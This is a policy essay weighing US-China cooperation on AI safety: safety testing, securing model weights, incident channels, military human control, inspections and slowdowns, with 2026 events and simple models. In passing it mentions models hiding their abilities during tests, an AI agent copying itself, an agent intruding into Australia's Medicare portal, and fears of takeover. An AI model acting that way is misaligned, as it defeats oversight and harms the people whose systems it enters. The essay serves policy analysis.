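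Many nationalists should share that objection, because permanent dominance would deny every nation but one its claim to govern itself. A calculation at w = 0 and h = 0 leaves out that objection, so it is a worse guide to nationalist opinion on dominance than on safety spending.

Even governments that care only about their own people might agree that nobody should dominate, as long as neither is too confident of winning. Suppose each government values dominating at 1, being dominated at 0.2 and lasting independence at 0.8. Each then prefers independence for both unless it thinks its chance of winning is above 75 percent. An agreement would be easier to reach early, before one side becomes that confident.

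### Making defeat less frightening

A government that expects its people to be enslaved or killed if it loses will take huge risks to win. It would have less reason to race if its rival could convince it that the losing side would be safe and prosperous. This assurance argument gives even a government that cares only about its own citizens a reason to treat foreigners well.

The promise can have an effect even if the rival only partly believes it. Suppose losing is worth 0.8 to a rival if the winner keeps the promise and 0.2 if the winner breaks it. The table uses the earlier example, in which racing raises a country's chance of winning from 30 to 70 percent and the risk of catastrophe without racing is 5 percent.

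| Chance the rival gives to the promise being kept | Value of losing to the rival | Highest total risk the rival would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 45% |
| 25% | 0.35 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 27% |
| 75% | 0.65 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.80 | 13% |

The winner may lose fairly little by keeping the promise. Refraining from enslaving people mainly means giving up a power the winner might never have wanted, whereas sharing profits means losing whatever is given away. Suppose restraint reduces the value of winning from 1 to 0.9, two countries each have an even chance of winning, and a race brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

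A country that makes the promise alone gains only if its rival's calmer behaviour cuts the total risk to about 7 percent or less. If both countries make the promise and would keep it, each one's expected value rises from 0.51 to 0.72 even if the risk stays at 15 percent, because each is protected if it loses. National interest therefore supports an exchange of promises much more strongly than a one-sided promise.

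### What would make the promise credible?

Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that preventive war becomes more plausible when a country can't credibly commit itself not to dominate. Nobody could enforce such a commitment after a decisive victory, and the same is true of a promise to share the gains.

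The strongest assurances would therefore leave the loser with some power of its own. A country could accept limits on missile defence and submarine tracking, so that its rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Mazarr argues that this ability kept the nuclear peace. A joint off-switch would serve a similar purpose if neither side could disable it alone. A superintelligence might find a way round both measures, so they would reassure a rival more if the lead were modest than if it were overwhelming.

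Inspections could show that a country wasn't secretly preparing to dominate. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI system examine a data centre and report only whether it complies, which would protect commercial and military secrets. Rendall and colleagues think advanced AI might also help countries make binding commitments. But the rival would first have to trust the AI used for either purpose, and a country that is behind may be the least able to check it.

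A government can also do things now that a would-be conqueror would avoid. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to AI alignment for the same reasons: no state gains when a rival loses control, and sharing signals that a country would prefer not to race. The signal is fairly weak, since a selfish country would share them too.

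Restraint is more convincing when it requires a sacrifice. Mazarr wants the United States to show that it won't use new AI abilities to subjugate others, and it could start with countries too weak to retaliate. How Washington treats them is some evidence of how it would treat a defeated China. The June 2026 order against foreign users was a poor start because it cut off both allies and rivals. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, doesn't help either, since it gives officials in Beijing no reason to expect that the loser would be treated well.

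## Which safety measures does national interest support, and which have governments adopted?

A promise to treat a defeated rival well is hard to check until it is too late. Many safety measures require much less trust, and a few don't need the rival's cooperation.

A government that counts only its own people (w = 0) should adopt a measure alone if the harm it prevents at home outweighs the money spent and the ground lost to the rival. If both countries adopt it, neither loses ground, and each also benefits from the other's caution. Suppose a testing rule costs each country that adopts it $20 billion, and a country that adopts it alone also loses ground worth $50 billion. The rule prevents $40 billion of harm at home if one country adopts it, and $80 billion in each country if both do. A country that acts alone is $30 billion worse off, but if both act, each is $60 billion better off.

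### Testing and research at home

National interest supports testing AI models before release, no matter what a rival country does. Testing lets developers fix flaws before they hurt anyone, and a country's own citizens are usually among a model's first users. A company can also run many tests while it builds its next model, so testing doesn't have to slow it down much. A cosmopolitan would spend more on testing and would also check for harms that fall mostly abroad, such as dangerous medical advice in Swahili.

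Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023 and 2024, and both renamed them in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, examine rivals' AI systems, and protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

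The last two tasks are obviously nationalist, but dropping bias isn't, because biased software harms compatriots as well as foreigners. A government that counts only its own people also has no reason to neglect loss of control, and the British institute still tests for it under its new name. The word "demonstrable" may matter more than either name change, because nobody can demonstrate an AI takeover in advance.

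The US government has also helped companies fix weaknesses that AI exposes. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Anthropic's Mythos model revealed serious flaws in the software of banks and other companies. The Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to fix these flaws and planned to do the same with smaller banks. This measure is easy to justify at w = 0 because it protects American depositors no matter who attacks the banks.

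China has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023, but these partly check for forbidden political content. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that Beijing considers the security of the regime and the party as well as international security. A test that stops a chatbot from criticising the party protects the regime but does not make the Chinese people safer.

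### Securing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can usually remove its safeguards. Protecting the weights improves a leading country's position, so a nationalist government should do it even if no other country does the same.

A cosmopolitan would also want to keep model weights away from criminals, but might go further and help laboratories in the rival country protect theirs. Even a purely nationalist government has some reason to help, because a terrorist who stole a Chinese model could use it to attack Americans. But the government would have to be sure that its security advice didn't make its own spies' work much harder.

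Protecting AI models from theft gains only limited time. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts models that anyone can download 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, even perfect security would keep would-be thieves only that far behind the leaders, because they could use the downloadable models instead. Limiting what those models can do for an attacker would therefore matter too, and one country can't manage that alone, because released weights spread across borders.

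In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have restricted the export of weights from the most powerful closed models and set security conditions for storing them abroad. In May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

On 15 November 2026 the United States announced a declaration with nine other countries, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security. Their definition of sensitive technology includes software and knowledge, so it probably covers model weights. But the declaration doesn't itself secure laboratories, and it matters more whether each government makes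 its own companies meet a security standard.

### Sharing safety findings

If an American laboratory learns how to stop a model from hiding its abilities during tests, Americans are safer when Chinese laboratories use the method too. By the earlier calculation, cutting the decade's risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points is worth about $65 billion to Americans. The United States should therefore share a finding that reduces the risk by that much, even if China offers nothing in return, unless sharing it would help China in other ways by more than $65 billion.

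*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines when joint research would help a rival too much, whether by advancing dangerous abilities, revealing sensitive information, or giving the other side an opportunity to do harm. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that shared protocols and methods for verifying what others are doing with AI may be suitable areas for cooperation. For example, a tool that shows how a data centre uses its chips doesn't make anyone's AI more capable.

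In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues write that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often "serves every party at little to no competitive cost", though they make an exception for sensitive intellectual property. The document came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the American side and Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance on the Chinese side.

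That seems right for some of the topics the consensus lists and doubtful for others. Filters that remove images of child abuse from training data give no country an advantage. Harder tests of a model's hacking ability are more delicate, because a good test may reveal how to attack. The consensus also calls for studies of how much AI helps a would-be attacker make a biological weapon. Publishing the detailed results would help attackers and endanger everyone, so a cosmopolitan wouldn't want more openness here than a nationalist would.

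Methods for controlling AI are the hardest case. A company that can rely on its AI agents can give them more valuable work, so a method that makes Chinese agents safer may also make them more useful to the Chinese army. A government at w = 0 would have to compare two effects that it could only guess at.

The consensus is good evidence that experts in rival countries can agree on what to study, but weaker evidence that sharing the research does those countries little harm. It cites Bucknall and colleagues to support the idea that rivals have a mutual interest in this research, but Bucknall is also a contributor to the consensus, so the two sources aren't independent. The contributors also chose to work on AI safety, and they don't have to defend their conclusions to a defence ministry. The contributor list includes staff of British, Japanese, South Korean, Indian and European Union government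 bodies and of a Chinese state research academy, but nobody from CAISI.

Bengio and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, a cosmopolitan funder might do more good by helping poorer countries and careless companies adopt those methods than by paying for new ones.

### The American and Chinese record

Governments can test, secure and publish without a rival's agreement. The remaining measures mostly depend on what the United States and China will do together.

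In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account that Lonergan quotes.

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the delegations discussed guardrails and planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. According to Lawder, Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" to keep America's lead, and he didn't think there would be talks on AI if China were ahead. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, however, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

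Xi returned the visit in September, and this time both governments put an AI agreement in writing. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a next exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese statement lists the same three things (*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, Xinhua, 2026). Xi also told Trump that the two countries should combine their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other" (*Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete*, Xinhua, 2026), a remark presumably aimed at American chip controls.

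In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But he told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two sides' differences, The Straits Times reports. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

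On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of superintelligence. He had previously argued that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has explained what the guardrails are, when the two sides will negotiate them or how they would apply. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

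### An incident channel

Warning a rival about an accident can stop it from mistaking the accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Even without such an agreement, a country has a national interest in warning its rival, because the warning protects its own people from retaliation. If a war with China would kill 10 million Americans, reducing its probability by one in a million would save 10 lives in expectation, worth $70 million at $7 million a life. That would probably pay for a small staff for a decade.

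A channel for reporting accidents also makes unreported intrusions look more suspicious. Suppose nine in ten intrusions by American AI agents into Chinese systems are accidents. Washington reports 80 percent of the accidents, and falsely reports 20 percent of the deliberate attacks as accidents. When Washington reports an intrusion as an accident, Beijing should lower its estimate of the chance that the intrusion was deliberate from 10 percent to about 3 percent. When Washington reports nothing, Beijing should raise that estimate to about 31 percent. An unreported accident is therefore more dangerous once the channel exists, and a government can report only the accidents it knows about.

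The most important part of the channel may therefore be domestic incident reporting. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and probably employ technical staff to handle this. Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

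The two governments have settled few of these details in public. In September, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. On 16 November, VOA cited a Reuters report that the mechanism was not yet working and that communication still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Direct contact might be enough in a slow crisis, but an attack by AI agents can be over before two officials can arrange to talk.

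A cosmopolitan would extend the channel to every country an accident might affect. The agent that opened files on Australia's Medicare portal harmed a country that would never fire missiles at the United States in response. At w = 0, the United States therefore has much less reason to warn Australia than China, though it would still have some reason to look after an ally.

### Human control of nuclear and military decisions

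A state that let AI launch nuclear weapons would put its own cities at risk, because the AI could respond to a false alarm and provoke real retaliation. Keeping the decision in human hands therefore makes sense at w = 0, whatever the rival does. One national argument for automation is that it could allow a country to retaliate even if a surprise attack killed its leaders, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for this reason. But a country with missiles on submarines can usually retaliate without such a system.

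Ordinary military decisions are different, because speed can win battles. An army that waits for a person to approve each strike may lose to one that doesn't. A government that considers only its national interest should therefore want the limit only if its rival accepts it too. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army has tried to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations.

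Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to a limit on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing that limit in two ways. He said humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but at another point he said only that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The narrower version would allow a general to approve an offensive and then leave drones to choose their own targets.

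Even the broader version would not guarantee much, because an officer who has to approve 200 targets an hour has 18 seconds for each and could satisfy the rule by pressing a button.

No written statement after the talks included the agreement, VOA reports, and the Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control over AI but not the armed forces. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it. Monitoring would be very hard, because an outsider watching a missile can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target, and a country could change the software in minutes. The agreement is therefore evidence that both leaders, or at least the American one, see the danger, but not that either military has changed how it operates.

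A cosmopolitan would want a stricter rule that covered every army. The understanding between the United States and China, if Beijing shares it, lowers the risk of war between them, but it doesn't protect civilians in a small country where foreign drones pick the targets.

### Verification of rivals

A purely nationalist government (w = 0) should always want to know what its rival is building, and it can spy without anyone's consent. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, better information often made a race riskier, so such information is most useful for supporting an agreement.

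Letting foreign inspectors in is a bigger step because they may learn secrets, so a nationalist government should accept them only if the rival does too. Whether inspections are good enough depends on how often they catch a cheat. In the earlier example of two evenly matched governments, each expects 0.57 if both hold back, 0.51 if both race, and 0.646 if it races alone. Let d be the chance that inspectors discover a secret race early enough for the other country to start racing as well. Then:

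value of cheating = d × 0.51 + (1 − d) × 0.646

The expected value of cheating falls below 0.57 once the chance of detection, d, is above about 0.56. Inspectors who catch three secret races in five would therefore be enough to deter cheating, provided that both governments believed the inspectors were that reliable. If racing alone brought a 90 percent chance of winning instead of 70 percent, undetected cheating would be worth 0.78, and inspectors would have to catch nearly four cheats in five.

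A cosmopolitan might open some laboratories to inspection first, hoping the rival would follow. The risk would make this a credible signal of good faith, but a hostile government could also use it to gather intelligence for a year without opening its own laboratories.

No American or Chinese agreement on AI includes inspections. Lonergan writes that the September measures have no means of enforcement or verification, and would neither restrain innovation nor change the balance of AI power. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid an accidental war, rather than arms control. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most that US-Chinese relations allow. Joint research on verification methods would be a low-risk next step, since Bucknall and colleagues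 consider it one of the safer areas for rivals to work on together.

### A joint slowdown

In the same example, a joint slowdown raises each country's expected value from 0.51 to 0.57. A government that considers only its own people's interests should agree to one if they lose less than 0.06 from the delay, or 6 percent of the value of a safe victory, and if it can check that the rival complies. With a loss of 0.03, the slowdown would be worthwhile only if racing added at least 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

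A cosmopolitan would count the gain to everyone else. If third countries have six times the population of either rival, and their people get 0.5 whoever wins, cutting the risk from 15 to 5 percent is worth 0.42 to the world, seven times what either rival gains for its own people. But people in third countries would wait longer for new medicines too, so a cosmopolitan wouldn't necessarily favour a long delay.

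The US and Chinese governments have both refused a slowdown. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China held the same position. That same month, China's government rejected American calls to slow down, though Xi talked more about keeping AI under control than Trump did. In May, Bessent had said that the aim was to get both the most innovation and the most safety, and that the US government didn't want to stifle innovation.

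The White House also objects to institutions that could supervise a worldwide slowdown. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control". According to Stan, Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. These statements don't rule out a deal between two countries, and the "joint guardrails" might become one.

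Washington does want to slow China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Trump said afterwards that he wanted China to get only "older chips". A government at w = 0 has reason to prefer slowing its rival to slowing itself, as long as the rival doesn't retaliate. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The controls may also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

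### A slowdown by one country alone

Slowing down may not make anyone safer if the rival keeps racing. In the example above, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if either country races, so a country that slowed down alone would fall behind without reducing the risk. A cosmopolitan would have no more reason to slow down alone than a nationalist.

The case for restraint is stronger if one careful country can lower the total risk. Suppose its restraint cuts that risk from 15 to 10 percent, but also cuts its chance of winning from 50 to 30 percent. At w = 0, slowing down is worth 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 0.40, compared with 0.51 for racing. Slowing down would be the better choice only for a government that thought defeat at least 76 percent as good as victory.

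Caring about foreigners lowers that threshold. With defeat still worth only 0.2 to its own people, a government that considered only the two rivals would slow down alone if it gave foreigners a weight of about 0.66 or more. If it also counted third countries, on the assumptions above, a weight of about 0.35 would be enough. The two views differ more on slowing down alone than on any other measure.

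Even a pure nationalist might approve a short delay to fix a dangerous flaw, as long as the delay was much shorter than the country's lead over its rivals.

Neither government has adopted a unilateral slowdown, though some American politicians want one. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. She said it couldn't wait until 2027, which leaves little time to negotiate with China first. Her position is consistent with w = 0 if she thinks American laboratories pose a much greater danger than falling behind does.

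### The measures compared

The second column of the table gives the verdict of a government that counts only its own people.

| Measure | National interest supports it | Would a cosmopolitan go further? | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and research at home | Alone | Yes, with more money and tests for harms abroad | US and British institutes, refocused on security in 2025; Chinese assessments of chatbots |
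| Securing model weights | Alone | Somewhat, by helping foreign laboratories | US withdrew its 2025 export rule; declaration against theft by ten countries |
| Sharing safety findings | Alone, if they don't help the rival much in other ways | Yes, but not with findings that help attackers | Singapore Consensus among experts; US and China planned to exchange testing practices |
| Incident channel | Alone for warnings, with the rival for a working channel | Yes, by including every country at risk | Agreed in September 2026, not working by mid-November |
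| Human control of nuclear weapons | Alone | Yes, by including every nuclear state | US and China agreed in 2024 |
| Human control of other military decisions | Only if the rival reciprocates | Yes, with stricter rules for all armies | Reported by Bessent, in no written statement |
| Inspections | Only if the rival reciprocates | Perhaps, by opening up first | None |
| Joint slowdown | Only if the rival reciprocates, and racing is dangerous enough | Yes, at a higher cost | Both governments refused |
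| Slowdown by one country | Rarely, except for a short delay within its lead | Yes, if it lowers the total risk | None |

No government has slowed AI development on its own, perhaps because governments give little weight to foreigners' interests. But that can't be why Washington and Beijing still had no working incident channel almost two months after announcing one, since the channel would protect both countries' own people.

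## Why might a government ignore a sound national case?

The national interest may give a country good reason to act, but its leaders make the decisions, and they need motives of their own. They may not believe in the danger, may care more about keeping power than about the people they govern, or may suspect that a rival will exploit their caution.

### Leaders who don't believe the danger

The $10 billion AI safety programme described earlier would be worth $646 billion to Americans if it cut the decade's risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A president who cares about Americans as much as the analysts do could still turn it down because he thinks the danger is smaller. If he thinks the danger, and therefore the reduction, is a hundredth as large, he would value the programme at about $6.5 billion, which is less than it costs.

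President Trump talks like such a president. In September 2026 he called growing concern about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only protection needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*. He has also accused China of stirring up opposition to American data centres. Someone who believes that may take each new warning as a sign of Chinese influence, so further warnings could make him less worried about AI.

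Shulman and Thornley's more ordinary explanation for disbelief is that most people find it hard to grasp how likely or how large a global catastrophe might be.

Trump's posts are an imperfect guide to what his government believes, however, since a president can think a danger is exaggerated and still let his officials take precautions. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that "It's not that the U.S. government doesn't think AI is risky", but that American leaders put competition first when they think about China. In the same month, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments had just held a dialogue on AI while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. About a week earlier, Scott Kennedy, a China specialist in Washington, had told the Los Angeles Times that a meeting before the summit looked "entirely unlikely".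 Over the summer, parts of the administration had also come to accept a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced models.

### Leaders who serve the regime

On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on AI in an official magazine. The Los Angeles Times summarised it as a warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and quoted a US official who thought the article reflected private thinking in Xi's government.

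That summary doesn't fit Chen's list of dangers very well. He names six, which the Chinese financial site 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) sets out at length:

1. "Hostile forces" using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours.
2. AI-driven cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos as one of his examples.
3. Foreign spies, and Chinese users who leak data to foreign AI products.
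4. Countries that restrict technology in the name of national security.
5. Strain on law and public order, including automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible.
6. AI in warfare.

None of these is an AI system that escapes human control. The first, which Chen says directly threatens China's political system, comes from people misusing AI. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who says officials fear things like a fake video of Xi making an announcement he never made. The article is therefore good evidence that China's security ministry worries about the party's hold on power, but weak evidence that Beijing fears losing control of AI.

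That worry can still lead to safety measures. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, Chen wants firmer party leadership, a platform for monitoring AI safety, earlier warning of risks from new technology, and regular guidance for companies. Monitoring set up to catch foreign propaganda might also catch an AI agent copying itself. The next table compares what a ruling party and its population would gain from four measures.

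| Measure | Protects the population? | Protects the ruling party? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping AI that escapes control | Yes | Yes |
| Telling the public about AI accidents | Yes | Often not, if the accidents are embarrassing |
| Removing criticism of the party from chatbots | No | Yes |
| Limiting the state's own AI surveillance | Yes | No |

In the first row, the regime's interest may be a stronger motive than the public's, because leaders who would lose everything in an AI takeover have reason to oppose one even if they care about no one else. But they might deal with the danger only at home. Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese Communist Party obviously wouldn't want an uncontrollable AI undermining its rule. He called it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would therefore want a negotiated solution,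 particularly while it was behind. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted by Infobae, also thinks Beijing views AI safety in terms of rivalry.

Elected leaders also have their own interests. Kennedy expected the September summit to produce few guardrails, if any, and thought this would probably suit both Trump and Xi but not be great for much of the world.

### Short terms and concentrated costs

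Suppose a president has two years left and counts only what happens while he is in office. If the danger is spread evenly over ten years, he counts a fifth of the benefit of reducing it. A fifth of $646 billion is $129 billion, still 13 times the cost of the $10 billion programme. But if the only way to get the same reduction were a delay that cost the economy $310 billion, he would refuse, even though the benefit to the country would be twice the cost. Short terms of office therefore explain a refusal to slow down better than they explain a research budget of $10 million a year. Short terms are also a poor excuse for anyone who expects superintelligence within two years, since the danger would then arrive before the next election.

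The costs of regulation also fall on fewer people than the benefits. Suppose a rule cuts the decade's risk by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth about $65 billion to Americans, and costs five AI companies $4 billion each. The rule is worth more than three times its cost. Yet the average American gains about $200, mostly as a tiny reduction in the chance of dying, while each company stands to lose 20 million times as much. The companies will certainly notice the rule, unlike most of the people it protects.

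Even people who understand the danger may leave the work to others. Shulman and Thornley write that many people would benefit from a safer world, but few have a self-interested reason to work for one, because each campaigner bears a large part of the burden and gets a small part of the benefit. They think politicians and regulators have had the same weak incentives on climate change.

Governments sometimes protect large, quiet majorities. Since the Reagan administration, US presidents have ordered federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules when agencies ignored the results. This gives officials a reason to take expected deaths seriously even before voters demand it. But the orders mostly apply to rules that an agency has already decided to write, so they help less when no agency wants to write one.

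Shulman and Thornley hope that committed campaigners can put catastrophic risk on the political agenda. They point to environmentalism, which grew from a fringe movement into a major moral priority. That took about six decades, and there may be less time to address the risks from AI.

### Relative gains

A government that cares about its position against a rival can reject a measure that would make its own people safer. Suppose a channel for reporting AI accidents is worth 5 units to the United States and 8 to China. The US government would accept it if it considered only its own country's gain, but would refuse if it subtracted more than five eighths of China's gain from that.

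Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. He said this was because they think the winner of the race takes everything. They may be concerned with relative gains, but they could equally be concerned for Americans and think defeat would be terrible for them. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said in September that "you cannot do safety from second place", which is a version of the second argument.

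Negotiators can overcome a moderate concern for relative gains by balancing what each side receives. If both countries gained 5 from the channel, only a government that disliked its rival's gains at least as much as it valued its own would refuse. In his November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted a relationship with China based on "balance and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times. Balancing a deal is difficult, though, because neither side knows exactly what the other would gain.

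### The 2024 Geneva talks

Distrust can keep two governments from acting on a shared interest even when neither minds the other's gains. In 2023, American and Chinese leaders met in Woodside, California, for their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel, and they approved a diplomatic effort that began in Switzerland the next year.

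A large American delegation went to Geneva with high hopes. Four people who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gives two explanations. One is that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a technology "as being a trap". The other is that they were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match people at every kind of mental work, so loss of control seemed remote from how China was using AI. Remler, who took part in the talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in such AI, or as ignorant of the risks, as it claims. He says it is behind because it lacks computing power. Sullivan and Remler both served the government whose proposals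 Beijing rejected, and the Chinese delegates might describe the meeting differently.

Even a small chance that a proposal is a trap can be enough reason for a government to reject it. Suppose a limit on AI development would leave China 10 points better off if the United States were sincere, but 30 points worse off if the limit were a trick to keep China behind. Beijing should refuse if it thinks the chance of a trick is above 25 percent. Whatever their merits, American chip controls presumably made a trick seem more likely.

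Now suppose China would also gain 10 from an incident channel, but would lose only 2 if the Americans abused it. Beijing should accept unless it thinks the chance of abuse is above 83 percent. This may be why the two governments could agree later in 2024 to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 to set up a dialogue and an incident channel, even though they could not agree on broader limits.

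American officials distrust new agreements partly because they have come to believe that earlier ones, on China's entry into the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity, put American companies at a disadvantage. Top officials also doubt that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement on AI.

Talks can be worthwhile even without trust. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials argue that the talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a sound reason for the US to attend, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send people who say very little.

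Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests avoiding the problem through what he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI for its own security, whatever the other did. CBS News also quotes Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, who thinks a coordinated slowdown may be the wrong way to approach Chinese companies and officials. She would begin with cybersecurity practices, misuse by terrorists and low-level technical talks. These approaches suit measures that benefit a country even if it acts alone, but they don't help with a slowdown, which is rarely worthwhile unless the rival joins.

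### Why the most optimistic actor sets the pace

Even if most governments and companies judge the danger correctly, a dangerous system might still reach the public, because it takes only one government or company to release it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. Shulman and Thornley apply it to AI, noting that those who most underestimate a system's dangers are the most likely to deploy it.

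Suppose five laboratories can each build a system that would do more harm than good. Each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. With ten laboratories, it is about 65 percent. A laboratory that wanted only to help the whole world could make the same mistake as one that wanted to help its own country.

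If the five laboratories agreed to release the system only when at least three of them thought it safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall below 1 percent. Giving every laboratory a veto would lower that chance further, but would also block more useful systems. If each laboratory had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a useful system dangerous, at least one would veto it 41 percent of the time.

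The curse is weaker if everyone relies on the same evidence. In the extreme case, all five laboratories always make the same mistake. The chance of a bad release then stays at 10 percent, but a vote no longer lowers it.

In a race, one optimist can also push more cautious governments into speeding up.

### What Mythos changed

All these obstacles existed in early 2026, and the White House still changed course. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue with China, but the team took a "far more laissez-faire" view and didn't seem particularly interested. In May 2026 he told the Los Angeles Times that this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

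The cause, according to that report, was Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had introduced that spring. People in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and health systems. It alarmed both governments, and before Trump's visit to Beijing, officials quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. A senior official said the White House wanted a channel for AI like those it already had with China in other sensitive areas.

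The timing supports this account, though a summit also gives both governments a reason to look for something to announce. If Mythos was the cause, Washington acted for a reason that a pure nationalist would accept, because the model threatened American banks and hospitals no matter who used it. The alarm was about hacking, so it is weaker evidence that the White House had come to fear an AI takeover.

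In China, the same model gave people reason both to compete and to talk. Remler said many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair", and Chen later cited Mythos as a sign that cyberattacks had entered a new stage.

### Do incidents persuade better than arguments?

American officials presented arguments about runaway AI in Geneva and made no progress, but a model that could break into banks brought the two governments back to the subject within weeks. Chan told the Los Angeles Times that China has been watching incidents such as the July break-in at Hugging Face "very closely" and is growing more concerned about loss of control. He also says China seems more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind, so the incidents may not be the only cause.

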